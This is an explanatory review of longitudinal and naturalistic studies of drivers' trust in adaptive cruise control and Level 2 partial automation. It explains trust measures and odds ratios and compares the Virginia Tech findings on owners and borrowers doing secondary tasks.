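# Drivers' trust in Level 2 driver-assistance systems over time, and what longitudinal studies show about secondary tasks

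## What Level 2 systems ask of drivers, and how trust and distraction are measured

A Level 2 driver-assistance system, also called partial automation, controls a car's speed, following distance and lane position while the driver watches the road and stays ready to act at any moment. Car makers sell these systems under their own names, such as Autopilot in the 2017 Tesla Model S, Pilot Assist in the 2018 Volvo XC90 and ProPILOT Assist in the 2019 Nissan Rogue. Drivers have less to do with their hands and feet than in ordinary driving, but they still have to watch the road as closely as before. A driver whose car has held its lane for a month without trouble may see less and less reason to keep watching.

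Researchers want to know whether drivers trust a Level 2 system more as they gain experience with it, and whether they do secondary tasks more often. A secondary task is anything a driver does that is not part of driving, such as texting, eating or using the radio. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) note in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* that much of the earlier research relied on driving simulators. That research did not show how people behave on real roads over weeks of commuting.

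### What the system does and what the driver keeps

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation by the six levels of SAE International's *J3016* (2021), from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A level describes the feature in use, not the car. The same car is at Level 0 when the driver does everything, at Level 1 when adaptive cruise control (ACC) works alone to hold a set speed and following distance, and at Level 2 when the car also steers continuously. A lane-keeping aid that nudges the car back as it drifts over a line acts only for a moment, so SAE does not count it as driving automation. Others use the term Level 2 more loosely; Cooper and colleagues, for instance, describe it as ACC and "Lane Keep Assist" working together.

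The driver remains responsible for what SAE International calls object and event detection and response, which means noticing things like a stopped lorry, a cyclist or a traffic cone and responding to them. A Level 2 system does a little of this, since it slows for the car ahead, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to watch for every event. Under SAE's definition of "supervise", the driver monitors the feature, corrects it when it acts wrongly and does the rest of the driving. SAE gives the example of a driver who notices in a curve that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car in front, and brakes.

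The driver also decides when to switch the system on. SAE expects only features at Level 3 and above to check that they are within the conditions they were designed for and to refuse to work outside them. A Level 2 system may keep steering through roadworks or heavy rain, so the driver has to judge whether it should.

At Level 3, the person behind the wheel need not supervise while the system is engaged and may look away, but must respond when the system asks them to intervene. The system has to ask early enough for a proper response. In SAE's example, a traffic-jam feature reaches a serious crash where emergency crews are directing cars off at the exit. The system asks the person to take over, and that person becomes the driver again. A Level 2 car may also give warnings, but its driver must not wait for one. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes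 the Level 2 role as "You drive, you monitor." PAVE (2026), a group that teaches the public about automated vehicles, is as strict in its April 2026 handout, which tells drivers to supervise constantly even with their feet off the pedals. Drivers of current Level 2 cars thus have the same duty as drivers of the 2017 to 2019 models above.

These are the roles that designers expect, and SAE describes them as technical, not legal. A Level 2 system remains Level 2 when the driver answers e-mail, so it can still miss hazards that the driver is no longer watching for.

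### Trust and reliance

Most of this research takes its definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on trust between people and between people and machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In a car, the agent is the driver-assistance system, the goal is to arrive, and the driver is clearly vulnerable at motorway speed. Reliance is the driver's behaviour, such as leaving the system on, taking a hand off the wheel or looking down.

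Lee and See treat trust, an attitude, and reliance, a behaviour, as separate steps in a chain. Experience and information shape a person's beliefs about the system, and those beliefs shape trust. Trust then shapes the person's intention to use the system, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Other factors, such as workload, confidence in one's own skill, and the effort of switching the system on, also affect this process, so trust guides reliance but does not determine it.

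Trust and reliance need separate measures because a driver's use of the system doesn't always match his trust in it. For example, a driver who doubts that his car can follow a sharp bend might still read a phone message for four seconds while the system steers, because he expects news from his child's school. He would report low trust on a questionnaire, but a camera would record high reliance. The next morning, on a straight road where he trusts the car completely, he might leave the system off because his exit is a minute away, and the camera would record no reliance. Determining whether trust explains secondary tasks in general would require data on many drivers.

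Calibrated trust matches what the system can do in the conditions at hand. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. According to *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), overtrust in more highly automated cars endangers the driver and other road users, while distrust leads people to drive by hand where the automation would have driven more safely and efficiently. A rise in trust therefore can't be judged good or bad without comparing it with the car's performance.

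Trust can also match a system's abilities on average but not in detail. Lee and See use the word specificity for how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, found some specificity among drivers who answered an online survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents' average agreement was 4.41 that they trusted the car to keep its speed and distance and 3.89 that they trusted it to stay centred in the lane, a difference that a single rating of trust in the system would have hidden.

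### What questionnaires catch and miss

Researchers have to infer trust because they can't observe it directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) groups the measures into self-report, behaviour and physiological signs such as heart rate. Self-report is the easiest to collect, and its best-known instrument is the scale Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000.

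Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the scale from a study of words, described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words by whether they had to do with trust, and the researchers collected more words from the students' own descriptions. Another 120 students then rated how closely each of the 96 remaining words related to trust or to distrust. For trust in machines, the two sets of ratings had a strong negative correlation (−0.95), and the researchers concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one continuum. A third group judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers used these judgments to group the words statistically into twelve clusters, and turned each cluster into a statement. Respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I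 can trust the system" on a seven-point scale.

None of this involved driving or any particular machine. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), the HRI Scale Database's entry on the scale, expert reviewers found no report of a validity test in the original publication. They could not tell whether the finished statements had ever been tested, or only the words behind them. The scale is widely used all the same, so Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) examined, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, whether it biases people's answers towards trust.

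One of the twelve statements, "I am familiar with the system," matters especially in longitudinal studies, because anyone who drives a car for six weeks becomes familiar with it. If a driver's answer to that statement rises from 1 to 7 and the other eleven answers stay the same, the average rises by half a point. That is a small effect, but some of the changes researchers look for are also small.

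Kohn and colleagues object more broadly that a rating reduces trust to a single value and can leave out its context, how it changes over time and the influence of outside biases. A driver who fills in a form on Friday has to combine five easy commutes and one frightening moment near a lorry into one number. Kohn and colleagues also cite the argument that people can trust and distrust the same thing at once, which a scale running from distrust to trust can't record.

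Questionnaires about behaviour are also limited because they rely on people to report their own lapses. Nordhoff and colleagues' respondents agreed that they monitored the car most of the time (4.34 out of 5) and mostly disagreed that they engaged in other activities (2.27). Yet more of them reported texting, eating and making calls with the automation on than in manual driving. Only 1% said they rarely watched the road, but drivers who often look away may not realise it or may prefer not to say so.

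### What cameras and warnings catch and miss

Filming drivers shows what they do without relying on their memory or candour. In the study by Cooper and colleagues, from the University of Utah and a research firm in Salt Lake City, a camera under the mirror filmed the road and the cabin, and a second filmed the display that showed whether the automation was on. Coders reviewed the video frame by frame and marked the start and end of each behaviour. For each secondary task, they noted what it was, whether the driver did it by hand and eye or by voice, and whether it involved a phone or the car's own screen. The distinction between hand and voice matters because visual-manual tasks take the eyes off the road and a hand off the wheel, so they interfere directly with the supervision that Level 2 requires, unlike listening to the radio.

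Even good video can't show that a driver who is staring ahead is thinking about work. Many studies also count clips rather than seconds, so a clip with one brief glance at a phone counts as much as a clip filled with texting. Hand position is even harder to interpret, because driving with both hands off the wheel is misuse in a car that requires a hand on it but normal use in current systems that allow hands-free driving.

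Researchers can count attention reminders, the warnings a car gives when it detects that the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road, without human coding. But the count depends on the car as much as on the driver, because manufacturers choose different triggers and delays. With a steering sensor, a driver can avoid a warning by keeping one hand on the wheel while holding a phone in the other. Cooper and colleagues add that a change in the number of warnings may reflect what drivers have learned about what triggers them and how serious they are. More warnings in week six could mean that drivers are paying less attention, or that they have learned how long they can ignore the warnings before anything happens.

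Drivers' behaviour can reflect things other than trust. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) measured trust partly through behaviour in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*. They put 30 people in a simulator that steered and held its speed but could not get around stopped cars, and measured trust by questionnaire, gaze, how long people waited before taking over, and heart rate. They took less monitoring of the road as a sign of more trust. But the participants were also competing for cash. They earned a point for each completed item of a letter-finding task and lost fifteen for coming too close to a stopped car. Someone who looked at the letters may have trusted the car, or wanted the money. Also, if looking away counts as trust by definition, the data cannot show whether trust makes people look away.

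### Following the same drivers over time

Cross-sectional studies offer a quick way to study the effect of experience by comparing new and experienced users on a single occasion, but the two groups may have differed before either used the system. Lee and See describe an experiment by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Years of flying may have raised the pilots' trust, but pilots also differ from students in training, age and choice of career, and a single comparison cannot separate these causes.

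People who dislike the idea of a car that steers itself don't buy one, and owners who lose trust in the system switch it off, so those still using it after two years are the people it suited. Nordhoff and colleagues ran their survey in the winter of 2020–21 and found many respondents through Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, owners' clubs and online forums, and by mail to employees of Toyota's European arm. They kept 1,137 responses, and 35% of those that named a make named Tesla. Just over half of the cars were less than two years old. High trust is unsurprising in such a group, and it doesn't show whether the same people trusted their cars as much on the first day. Nordhoff and colleagues recommend that future studies follow trust over time.

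A longitudinal study measures the same drivers repeatedly and compares each with their earlier self, so a person's general readiness to trust or fondness for gadgets cannot explain changes over time. Cooper and colleagues started with 30 people who had never used a Level 2 system and filmed them for six to eight weeks. Longitudinal results can still be distorted if winter arrives halfway through, if drivers forget the cameras and relax, or if those who hate the system drop out.

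Most of the studies are also naturalistic, meaning cameras and sensors record people during their ordinary driving. The behaviour is realistic, but drivers choose when to use the automation. If they switch it on when the road is empty and off when traffic thickens, comparing automated with manual minutes partly compares easy with hard driving. Extra texting with the system on might then be due to the empty road. To address this, the Utah researchers told drivers not to use the automation on one day each week.

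### How to read an odds ratio

Studies of distraction often report odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of percentages. Suppose coders watch 100 clips of manual driving and see a secondary task in 10. The share of clips with a task is 10%, and the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. If the odds double under automation, they become 0.22. The share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it rises to 0.22 / 1.22, or about 18%, rather than 20%.

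In general, if p is the share in manual driving and OR is the odds ratio, the share with automation is

OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p).

For rare behaviour, the odds ratio is fairly close to the ratio of the shares, though the two differ more when the odds ratio is large. If 2% of manual clips show a phone in the hand, the odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Multiplying them by twelve gives 0.245, a share of about 20%, or ten times the original. The difference is much larger for common behaviour. If half of all clips show some secondary task, doubling the odds raises the share to 67%, an increase of a third.

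Readers therefore need the starting share to interpret an odds ratio. A twelvefold increase in the odds would raise one behaviour from 2% of clips to 20% and another from 20% to 75%.

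## Trust ratings over repeated drives

The most detailed records of how trust changes from one drive to the next come from studies of ACC, not Level 2 systems. A driver using ACC still steers, but otherwise has much the same problem as a Level 2 driver. The system works in ordinary traffic but fails in situations its sensors can't handle, and the driver has to know which situations those are.

### Ten drives with adaptive cruise control

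In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) recruited fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). The drivers first read the owner's manual on how the system works and where its limits lie. Each then drove a test car with ACC along the same route ten times within two months. The researchers tracked how well the drivers learned to use ACC, how much they trusted and accepted it, and how their mental model of it (their own picture of what it can and cannot do) changed.

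Trust rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, in a pattern that psychologists call the power law of learning. The law originally described the time people need for a task they are practising. If the first attempt takes a time T₁, the nth attempt takes

Tₙ = T₁ × n⁻ᵇ,

where b is a positive number that sets how fast people improve. For a trust rating that climbs towards a final level, the same form can describe the gap between the current rating and that level. Suppose b is 1, a value chosen here only to make the arithmetic easy. Taking the gap after the first drive as the starting point, half of it has closed after the second drive, four fifths after the fifth and nine tenths after the tenth. The second to fifth drives thus do far more than the five that follow.

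In the Chemnitz data, trust levelled off at a relatively high level after the fifth drive and did not decline afterwards. By then the drivers had covered 185 km in 3.5 hours, or about 42 minutes per drive. Someone who commutes that long each way would make five such drives by Wednesday morning of the first week. But these drivers spread their ten drives over as much as two months, so the fifth may have come weeks after the first. The study can't separate the effect of hours of driving from that of having time to think the experience over.

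The fixed route makes the ten ratings comparable, since nobody's trust rose merely because their later drives were easier. But the drivers got to know ACC on only one stretch of road, and trust that levelled off there could change again on a mountain pass or in a city at rush hour. Fifteen people are also too few to show whether some drivers' trust follows a quite different curve from the average.

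The drivers retained their trust better than their knowledge of the system. Limitations that they had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. For example, a driver who reads that ACC may not react to a stationary car, then completes ten drives without coming up behind one, may have forgotten the limitation by the time he does. His trust rating would be the same after the tenth drive as after the fifth, although his trust had become less well calibrated. Beggiato and colleagues therefore recommend that cars periodically remind drivers of the system's limits.

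### What drivers hear about the system beforehand

All fifteen drivers in the road study had accurate information from the start. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, also describes a simulator experiment that varied this information. Its 51 participants drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks. The ACC was identical for everyone, and so were the problems it ran into. Only the written description differed:

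- Seventeen people read a correct description.
- Seventeen read an idealised description that left out the problems they were going to meet.
- Seventeen read an overcritical description that also warned of problems that never occurred.

Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers and, from a lower starting level, among those given the overcritical description. Drivers given the idealised description began with slightly higher trust, but it fell over the three drives and did not recover. Since everyone met the same failures, the failures alone can't explain the decline. Beggiato concludes that a failure need not reduce trust if the driver knows about it in advance.

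Throughout each drive, participants also worked on the Surrogate Reference Task, a visual search task that researchers use as a stand-in for real secondary tasks. Beggiato inferred from their pace on the task whether they expected trouble, reasoning that a driver who expects trouble will leave the task alone for a while. Correctly informed drivers slowed their work on the task before situations in which the ACC might fail. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met a failure, but then did so in similar situations on later drives. Drivers given the overcritical description had already become less cautious by the second drive, because the problems they had expected had not occurred.

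Trust therefore had no simple relationship with secondary-task behaviour. The correctly informed drivers trusted the ACC more with each drive and still looked up at the right moments. Drivers in the idealised group learned when to look up even as their trust fell.

It was reasonable for the overcritical group to forget the warnings, because the problems did not exist in the simulator. On a real road, however, a driver can't tell a false warning from a true warning about something rare, because nothing happens for weeks in either case. The road study's result is therefore more worrying, since drivers gradually forgot real limitations they had not encountered.

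In the simulator experiment, researchers assigned drivers a secondary task and had them work on it continuously, so their pace shows when they paused, but not whether they would have chosen to text on their own commute. The experiment also ended after three drives, whereas trust on the road took five to settle. With more drives, trust among those given the idealised description might have levelled off, or even recovered as they became familiar with the problems.

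### Before, just after and two weeks after driving a Level 2 car

Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, measured trust in cars that also steered. They analysed answers from 106 employees of Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, who had never driven or ridden in a Level 2 car. In one session, each participant drove and rode in two of six 2016 models: a Tesla Model S and Model X, a Mercedes E-200 and E-350-E, and a Volvo XC90 and V90. They drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, while an expert in the front passenger seat explained the functions and prompted them to use the automation.

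The researchers described twelve situations rather than asking for one overall rating. For each, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system could handle it without their taking over. They answered before the session, immediately afterwards and two weeks later.

| Situation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later | What Walker and colleagues report about the 2016 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
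| Keeping lane and distance in average motorway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 | All could cope |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 | All could cope |
| Car overtakes on the right | 3.55 | 3.67 | 3.60 | All could detect the other car |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 | Bad weather makes road markings harder to detect |
| Roadworks with yellow and white markings | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.80 | All performed poorly |
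| Slow car merges from the right | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.26 | No specific limit given |
| Deer crosses the motorway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 | None could detect animals |
| Lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 | None could handle it |
| Motorway curve | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 | Cars sometimes left the lane in tight curves |
| Following a motorcycle | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.15 | The Volvos could not detect motorcycles |
| Speed limit drops | 3.71 | 3.30 | 3.37 | Only the Mercedes cars could adapt |
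| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 | No specific limit given |

After the session, participants trusted the cars more to keep their lane and distance and to respond to hard braking ahead. They trusted the cars less in rain, at night, in curves, when encountering a deer and where a lane ended. Trust fell most for curves, where most participants had seen the car's limits. Walker and colleagues conclude that people had generally overestimated the cars beforehand and that their trust was better calibrated afterwards.

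The average rating over the twelve situations shows little of this. It fell only from 3.29 before the session to 3.10 just after it and 3.02 two weeks later, which alone would suggest mild disappointment. Meanwhile, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings grew from 2.20 to 2.77 points. Participants had learned to distinguish more sharply between what the cars did well and what they did badly, an ability that Walker and colleagues call resolution.

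Walker and colleagues made twelve comparisons, so they required a p-value of .004 or less to guard against chance findings. They also planned to compare pairs of ratings only where an overall test across all three occasions showed a difference. They count the drop for rain as a change even though its overall test gave p = .039, which misses their threshold, yet they count roadworks, with a lower p-value of .017, as no change. By their own rule, rain should be excluded, which leaves six clear changes between the first two questionnaires.

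The fall in the night-time trust rating counts as better calibration only if the cars perform worse in the dark, and the researchers name no specific failure of these cars at night. They judged calibration from published descriptions of the systems and from what happened on the drives, without testing the cars. Their case for better calibration is strong for a deer, which no car in the study could detect, but much weaker for night driving.

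Participants also revised their trust in situations they had not encountered, such as the deer. Walker and colleagues take this as a sign that driving experience helps people judge unfamiliar situations better. But each event began with a presentation on partial automation, and the experts kept explaining the system during the drives, so someone may have told the participants about animals. The study had no group that heard the presentation without driving, and Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences.

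Most of the changes lasted for two weeks, but trust in lane and distance keeping slipped back and no longer differed reliably from the first rating. Trust in the system when following a motorcycle fell significantly only by the third questionnaire, so late that the researchers hesitate to attribute the change to the drive. Participants still had less trust in the system's handling of hazards they had not encountered, such as the deer, whereas Beggiato's ACC drivers forgot limits they had not encountered. This may be because the Dutch participants had only one session, and so no series of uneventful drives during the study in which to forget.

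The sample was also selective. Another 60 people took part but did not complete all three questionnaires, and 77% of those who completed them were men. Road-authority staff may know more about traffic technology than the average buyer, but they still overestimated what the cars could do.

The specific ratings were soon out of date. Mercedes added pedestrian and animal recognition to its 2017 models, and Volvo's next version of Pilot Assist, in the 2017 XC90, detected pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. A driver who learned in 2016 that the car would not detect a deer could have trusted the following year's model too little, at least in that respect. Drivers need to calibrate their trust to a particular car and its software, so they can't apply the lessons of a 2016 test drive unchanged to current systems.

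### An hour in a Toyota Corolla

Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, also took repeated ratings, but within one drive. In their Delft University of Technology study, 30 people drove a 2020 Toyota Corolla hybrid for about an hour, partly by hand and partly with the automation on. The route ran along quiet and busy motorways and a narrow, winding road with an 80 km/h limit. Eighteen participants had used ACC before, and fourteen of those had also used steering support.

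Participants filled in the trust scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury before and after the drive. Converted to percentages, experienced users' average score fell from 61.7% to 60.7%, while newcomers' rose from 66.3% to 71.8%. Neither the overall change nor the difference between the groups was statistically significant. However, newcomers' trust may still have changed, because a rise of 5.5 points would be hard to detect in a group of only twelve. The standard deviation of their scores also grew from 7.4 to 16.8 points. An hour with the car may have raised some newcomers' trust and lowered others', leaving the average almost unchanged.

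Every 40 seconds, an experimenter asked drivers for spoken ratings of their trust in the automation and in the traffic situation as a whole. With the automation on, trust in the automation averaged 75.4% and trust in the situation 83.7%. Stapel and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects drivers' confidence in themselves, since a driver who doubts the system can still feel safe if he expects to correct it in time. Trust in the situation was about two points lower with the automation than in manual driving. Trust in the automation hardly varied between types of road.

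These drivers had many chances to see the system's limits. The Corolla's steering support could not keep the car in its lane without the driver's continuous help, and it conflicted with the driver's steering about three times a minute. After the drive, participants generally disagreed that the automation had always acted appropriately, but those who had experienced more conflicts did not report lower trust. Drivers who see the steering support as an aid that needs constant correction may not regard a conflict as a failure. The same conflict would be more surprising in a car that steers by itself for minutes at a time.

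Perceived risk did not change significantly either. On the questionnaires, it fell from 37.8% to 32.5% among newcomers and from 38.5% to 35.4% among experienced users. Participants could also report risk as it arose by squeezing a sensor on their thumb, but half sometimes forgot. Stapel and colleagues then tried to detect risky moments from heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance. Their model correctly identified 59% of risky events and 64% of uneventful moments, which they judged too inaccurate to be useful. Tracking a driver's trust over months from body signals alone would be even harder.

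The Corolla drivers said they would be no more willing to make a phone call with the automation on than in manual driving, and slightly less willing to text. They said this after an hour in a university's car with an experimenter in the back seat, so their answers can't show what they would do on their own after a month.

### Repeated drives at Level 3

L3Pilot, a European research project on automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, followed both trust and secondary tasks over repeated use. Researchers treat changes in these as behavioural adaptation. Wörle (2021), in *Driving simulator study on long-term effects on user acceptance and behavioural adaptation*, uses the OECD's 1990 definition of the term, which covers behaviour that follows a change to the road, the vehicle or its users and was unintended by the people who made the change. Attitudes, attention and driving performance can all adapt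 in this sense.

*Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* describes a simulator study in which 30 people used a Level 3 motorway system over six sessions. They could switch it on and off as they liked and choose their own secondary tasks. By the fourth session, they trusted the system more and felt safer than in the first, and they spent more of the automated driving time on secondary tasks, especially those that needed both hands. They also felt less need to monitor the system and paid less attention to the road. Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) report a study with the same format and 61 drivers, who could also decide when to use the automation.

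The project's report *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* covers two studies of repeated use besides the simulator work, one as part of the road tests and one in a Wizard of Oz vehicle, in which a hidden human driver imitates the automation. Across these studies, drivers got used to the system, gained trust in it and judged it favourably.

At Level 3, drivers may do secondary tasks while the system is engaged, so someone who watches the road in the first session and reads a magazine in the fourth has learned to use the system as intended. A Level 2 driver who did the same would have stopped supervising. The L3Pilot results show that trust and secondary tasks can increase together over a few sessions when drivers are free to look away, but not whether drivers who have to keep watching would also look away more.

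Wörle and Metz report in *Misuse or abuse of automation* that half of the participants in a simulator study of adaptation to a Level 3 system slept at some point. Level 3 lets drivers look away from the road but not sleep, because they have to take over on request, and sleep made people worse at this. Participants may have been more willing to sleep because they were in a simulator, where a crash can't kill anyone.

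### Where trust starts and when it settles

A new user's initial trust depends on what they have heard. Walker and colleagues' participants had never driven a Level 2 car, and the researchers suspect that media reports about self-driving cars had raised their expectations. In the Chemnitz simulator, reading a page of text raised or lowered drivers' initial trust. The effect of an overcritical text did not last, which suggests that a car maker can introduce a system cautiously without losing much trust in the long run.

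Over repeated drives, trust rises when the system works and any failures are ones the driver expected. In Kazi's *Designer Driving*, 15 people drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control over ten days, and trust rose among those whose system was reliable. Unexpected failures lower trust, as they did for Beggiato's drivers who were given the idealised description and for Walker's participants in curves.

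A single failure does not always lower trust. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) exposed 26 people, some of them regular ACC users, to a critical situation in which the system failed. Afterwards, the participants had more accurate mental models of the system but trusted it as much as before. How much they trusted it also made no difference to how they reacted.

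The best estimate of when trust settles is Beggiato and colleagues' fifth drive, after 3.5 hours at the wheel, but it comes from well-informed drivers using a Level 1 system on a single route. A Level 2 system also steers, which gives drivers more to learn and more ways to be surprised, so trust in it might take longer to settle. Walker and colleagues' three questionnaires and the hour in the Corolla can't show whether it does, since each covers a single session. The University of Utah team's surveys, described in the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, are better suited to the question because they measured drivers' trust at intervals over six to eight weeks of commuting.

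If trust in Level 2 systems settles about as fast as trust in ACC, the timing of the first rating matters. A researcher who first asks commuters about trust at the end of their first week may have missed most of the rise. Later ratings would then look flat, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that experience makes no difference. Studies of owners who have had their car for months have the same problem, because the owners' trust may have changed a great deal before the first rating. It may also change again when the car encounters a situation they once read about and have since forgotten.

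## Owners and borrowers in the Virginia Tech driving studies

*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) compared owners who had used driver-assistance systems for months with drivers who had just been lent them. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had filmed the two groups in separate naturalistic driving studies. Owners did secondary tasks more often with the systems on than off, while borrowers did them less often. The researchers, who published a journal version in 2021, concluded that drivers are wary of the systems at first and later rely on them too much. However, they inferred this change from the difference between the groups and did not observe it in any driver.

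### Thirty owners and 120 borrowers

Between November 2016 and June 2018, the institute filmed 50 people from the Washington area in their own cars, for about a year each. Dunn and colleagues analyzed data from 30 of them. The analysis relied on software to identify which functions were on from the dashboard icons, and most of the other 20 cars had icons that were hard to tell apart. The 30 owners were aged 25 to 77, and 22 were men. They received no training, and when they joined, they said they knew and trusted the systems in their cars.

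Twelve owners drove Teslas (the 2015 and 2016 Model S and the 2017 Model X). The other cars were:

- Acura: 2014 MDX, 2015 TLX and 2016 RDX
- Ford: 2015 and 2017 Fusion
- Honda: 2016 and 2017 Accord
- Hyundai: 2015 and 2016 Genesis and 2016 Sonata
- Chrysler and Jeep: 2017 Pacifica and 2014 Cherokee

The two Sonatas had ACC but only warned the driver about leaving the lane. The rest combined ACC with some form of steering support.

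The borrowers were 120 people aged 25 to 54, half of them women. Each drove one of ten cars for four weeks between September 2016 and December 2017. The institute had two each of the 2015 Tesla Model S, 2017 Audi Q7, 2015 Infiniti Q50, 2016 Mercedes E350 and 2016 Volvo XC90. Most borrowers had little or no experience with driving automation. In a session of about an hour and a half, a researcher explained the car, demonstrated the functions on the road and then let the borrower drive.

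The average owner drove for 421 hours during the study, including 50 with both adaptive cruise control and steering support on. The average borrower drove for 58 hours, including nearly ten with both on. All the cars required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which some current cars do not. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which paid for the analysis, notes that much of the earlier research covered the first versions of Level 2 systems, and that manufacturers have since refined the software and added driver monitoring.

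### What the coders watched and counted

For the owners, Dunn and colleagues sampled pairs of ten-second clips. Each pair showed the same driver once with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane keeping both on, and once with both available but off. The paired clips also matched in time of day, weekday or weekend, and speed to within 5 mph. Each clip came from a different trip. This gave 200 pairs, or 67 minutes of video from more than 12,000 hours of driving. Smaller sets of pairs covered ACC alone and lane keeping alone.

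The borrowers' clips lasted fifteen seconds and came from stretches above 40 mph with visible lane markings. There were 1,388 clips with both functions on, 1,139 with one on and 1,228 with neither. The researchers did not match these clips, so the comparison between automated and manual driving is less well controlled than the one for owners, although it uses far more video.

Coders noted whether each clip contained a secondary task and sorted the tasks into four kinds:

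- Visual tasks take the eyes off the road, such as looking at a pedestrian.
- Manual tasks occupy a hand, such as holding a phone.
- Visual-manual tasks do both, such as texting.
- Cognitive tasks occupy the mind, such as talking to a passenger or on a hands-free phone.

The overall figures therefore count a driver who is chatting with her daughter in the same way as one who is typing a message.

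### Opposite results for the two groups

| Measure | Owners, both on | Owners, both off | Borrowers, both on | Borrowers, both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with any secondary task | 58% | 47% | 60% | 69% |
| Time with eyes off the road ahead | 20.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Time looking at things unrelated to driving | 10.7% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Off-road glances longer than two seconds | 4.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
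| Clips rated drowsy | 0.6% | 0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |

Among owners, the odds ratio for doing any secondary task with both functions on was 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 2.30. The lower end of the interval is just above 1, so the difference is barely statistically significant. For visual, manual and visual-manual tasks combined, the odds ratio was 1.81 (1.20 to 2.74). The odds of doing cognitive tasks did not change reliably, and neither ACC alone nor lane keeping alone made a significant difference.

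AAA Carolinas' press release *Long-Term Use of Advanced Driver Assistance Technologies Can Result in Disengaged Drivers* (2019) reported that experienced drivers were "nearly twice as likely" to drive distracted with the systems on. That phrase presents an odds ratio of 1.81 as if it were a ratio of shares. The share of owners' clips with a visual-manual task rose by a third, from 24% to 32%.

Borrowers' odds of doing a secondary task were 1.38 times as high when driving by hand as with both functions on (1.16 to 1.64). Most of that difference came from cognitive tasks, for which the odds ratio was 1.51 (1.26 to 1.80). Their odds of doing tasks that involve the eyes or hands did not differ significantly between the two conditions. They mainly talked less with the systems on, possibly because they more often had company on the trips they drove by hand.

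Owners and borrowers differed more clearly in their glances. Time spent looking at things unrelated to driving is a better sign of distraction than total time with eyes off the road ahead, which includes the mirror and instrument checks a careful driver needs to make. Owners spent more than twice as much time on non-driving glances with both functions on, while borrowers spent less. Both differences were statistically significant. Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, that drivers looked away from the road longer with automation on than with it available but off.

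Coders rated drivers as drowsy if their eyes were at least four-fifths closed for more than 12% of a minute. Across all settings, four of the owners' 695 usable clips met this standard. Among borrowers, 17 of 317 clips met it with both functions on and 10 of 290 with both off, a difference that could be due to chance. Dunn and colleagues mention a possible harmful effect of automation in their summary but conclude elsewhere that the systems did not cause unusual drowsiness.

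### The three phases

To explain why the groups differed, Dunn and colleagues extended an account by Saad and colleagues, in which drivers first learn a system and then integrate it into their everyday driving. The new version has three phases.

In the novelty phase, drivers test the system in live traffic to learn what it can do. They may not trust it fully, so they don't use it to free themselves for other things. In the post-novelty phase, they have a working understanding of the system and may begin to rely on it too much. In the experienced phase, they use it often and have little left to do, so they may grow inattentive or drowsy. Their reliance can keep growing if nothing has gone wrong.

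Dunn and colleagues place the borrowers in the novelty phase for their whole four weeks and treat the owners as mostly past it. A driver new to the system might spend the first week watching the lane markings to check whether the car will hold a particular bend. By the second month she might no longer check, and by the sixth she might read her messages there.

The account is plausible and fits the owners' results. Its weak point is the claim that the borrowers would have become like the owners if they had kept the cars.

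### How well the comparison supports them

Owners chose their cars and often paid extra for the technology. Someone who buys a car that helps with steering may want to do other things while driving, and may do them from the first day. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, describes some drivers who, from the start, were more distracted when using the system. A group of such drivers would produce the owners' results even if their behavior never changed.

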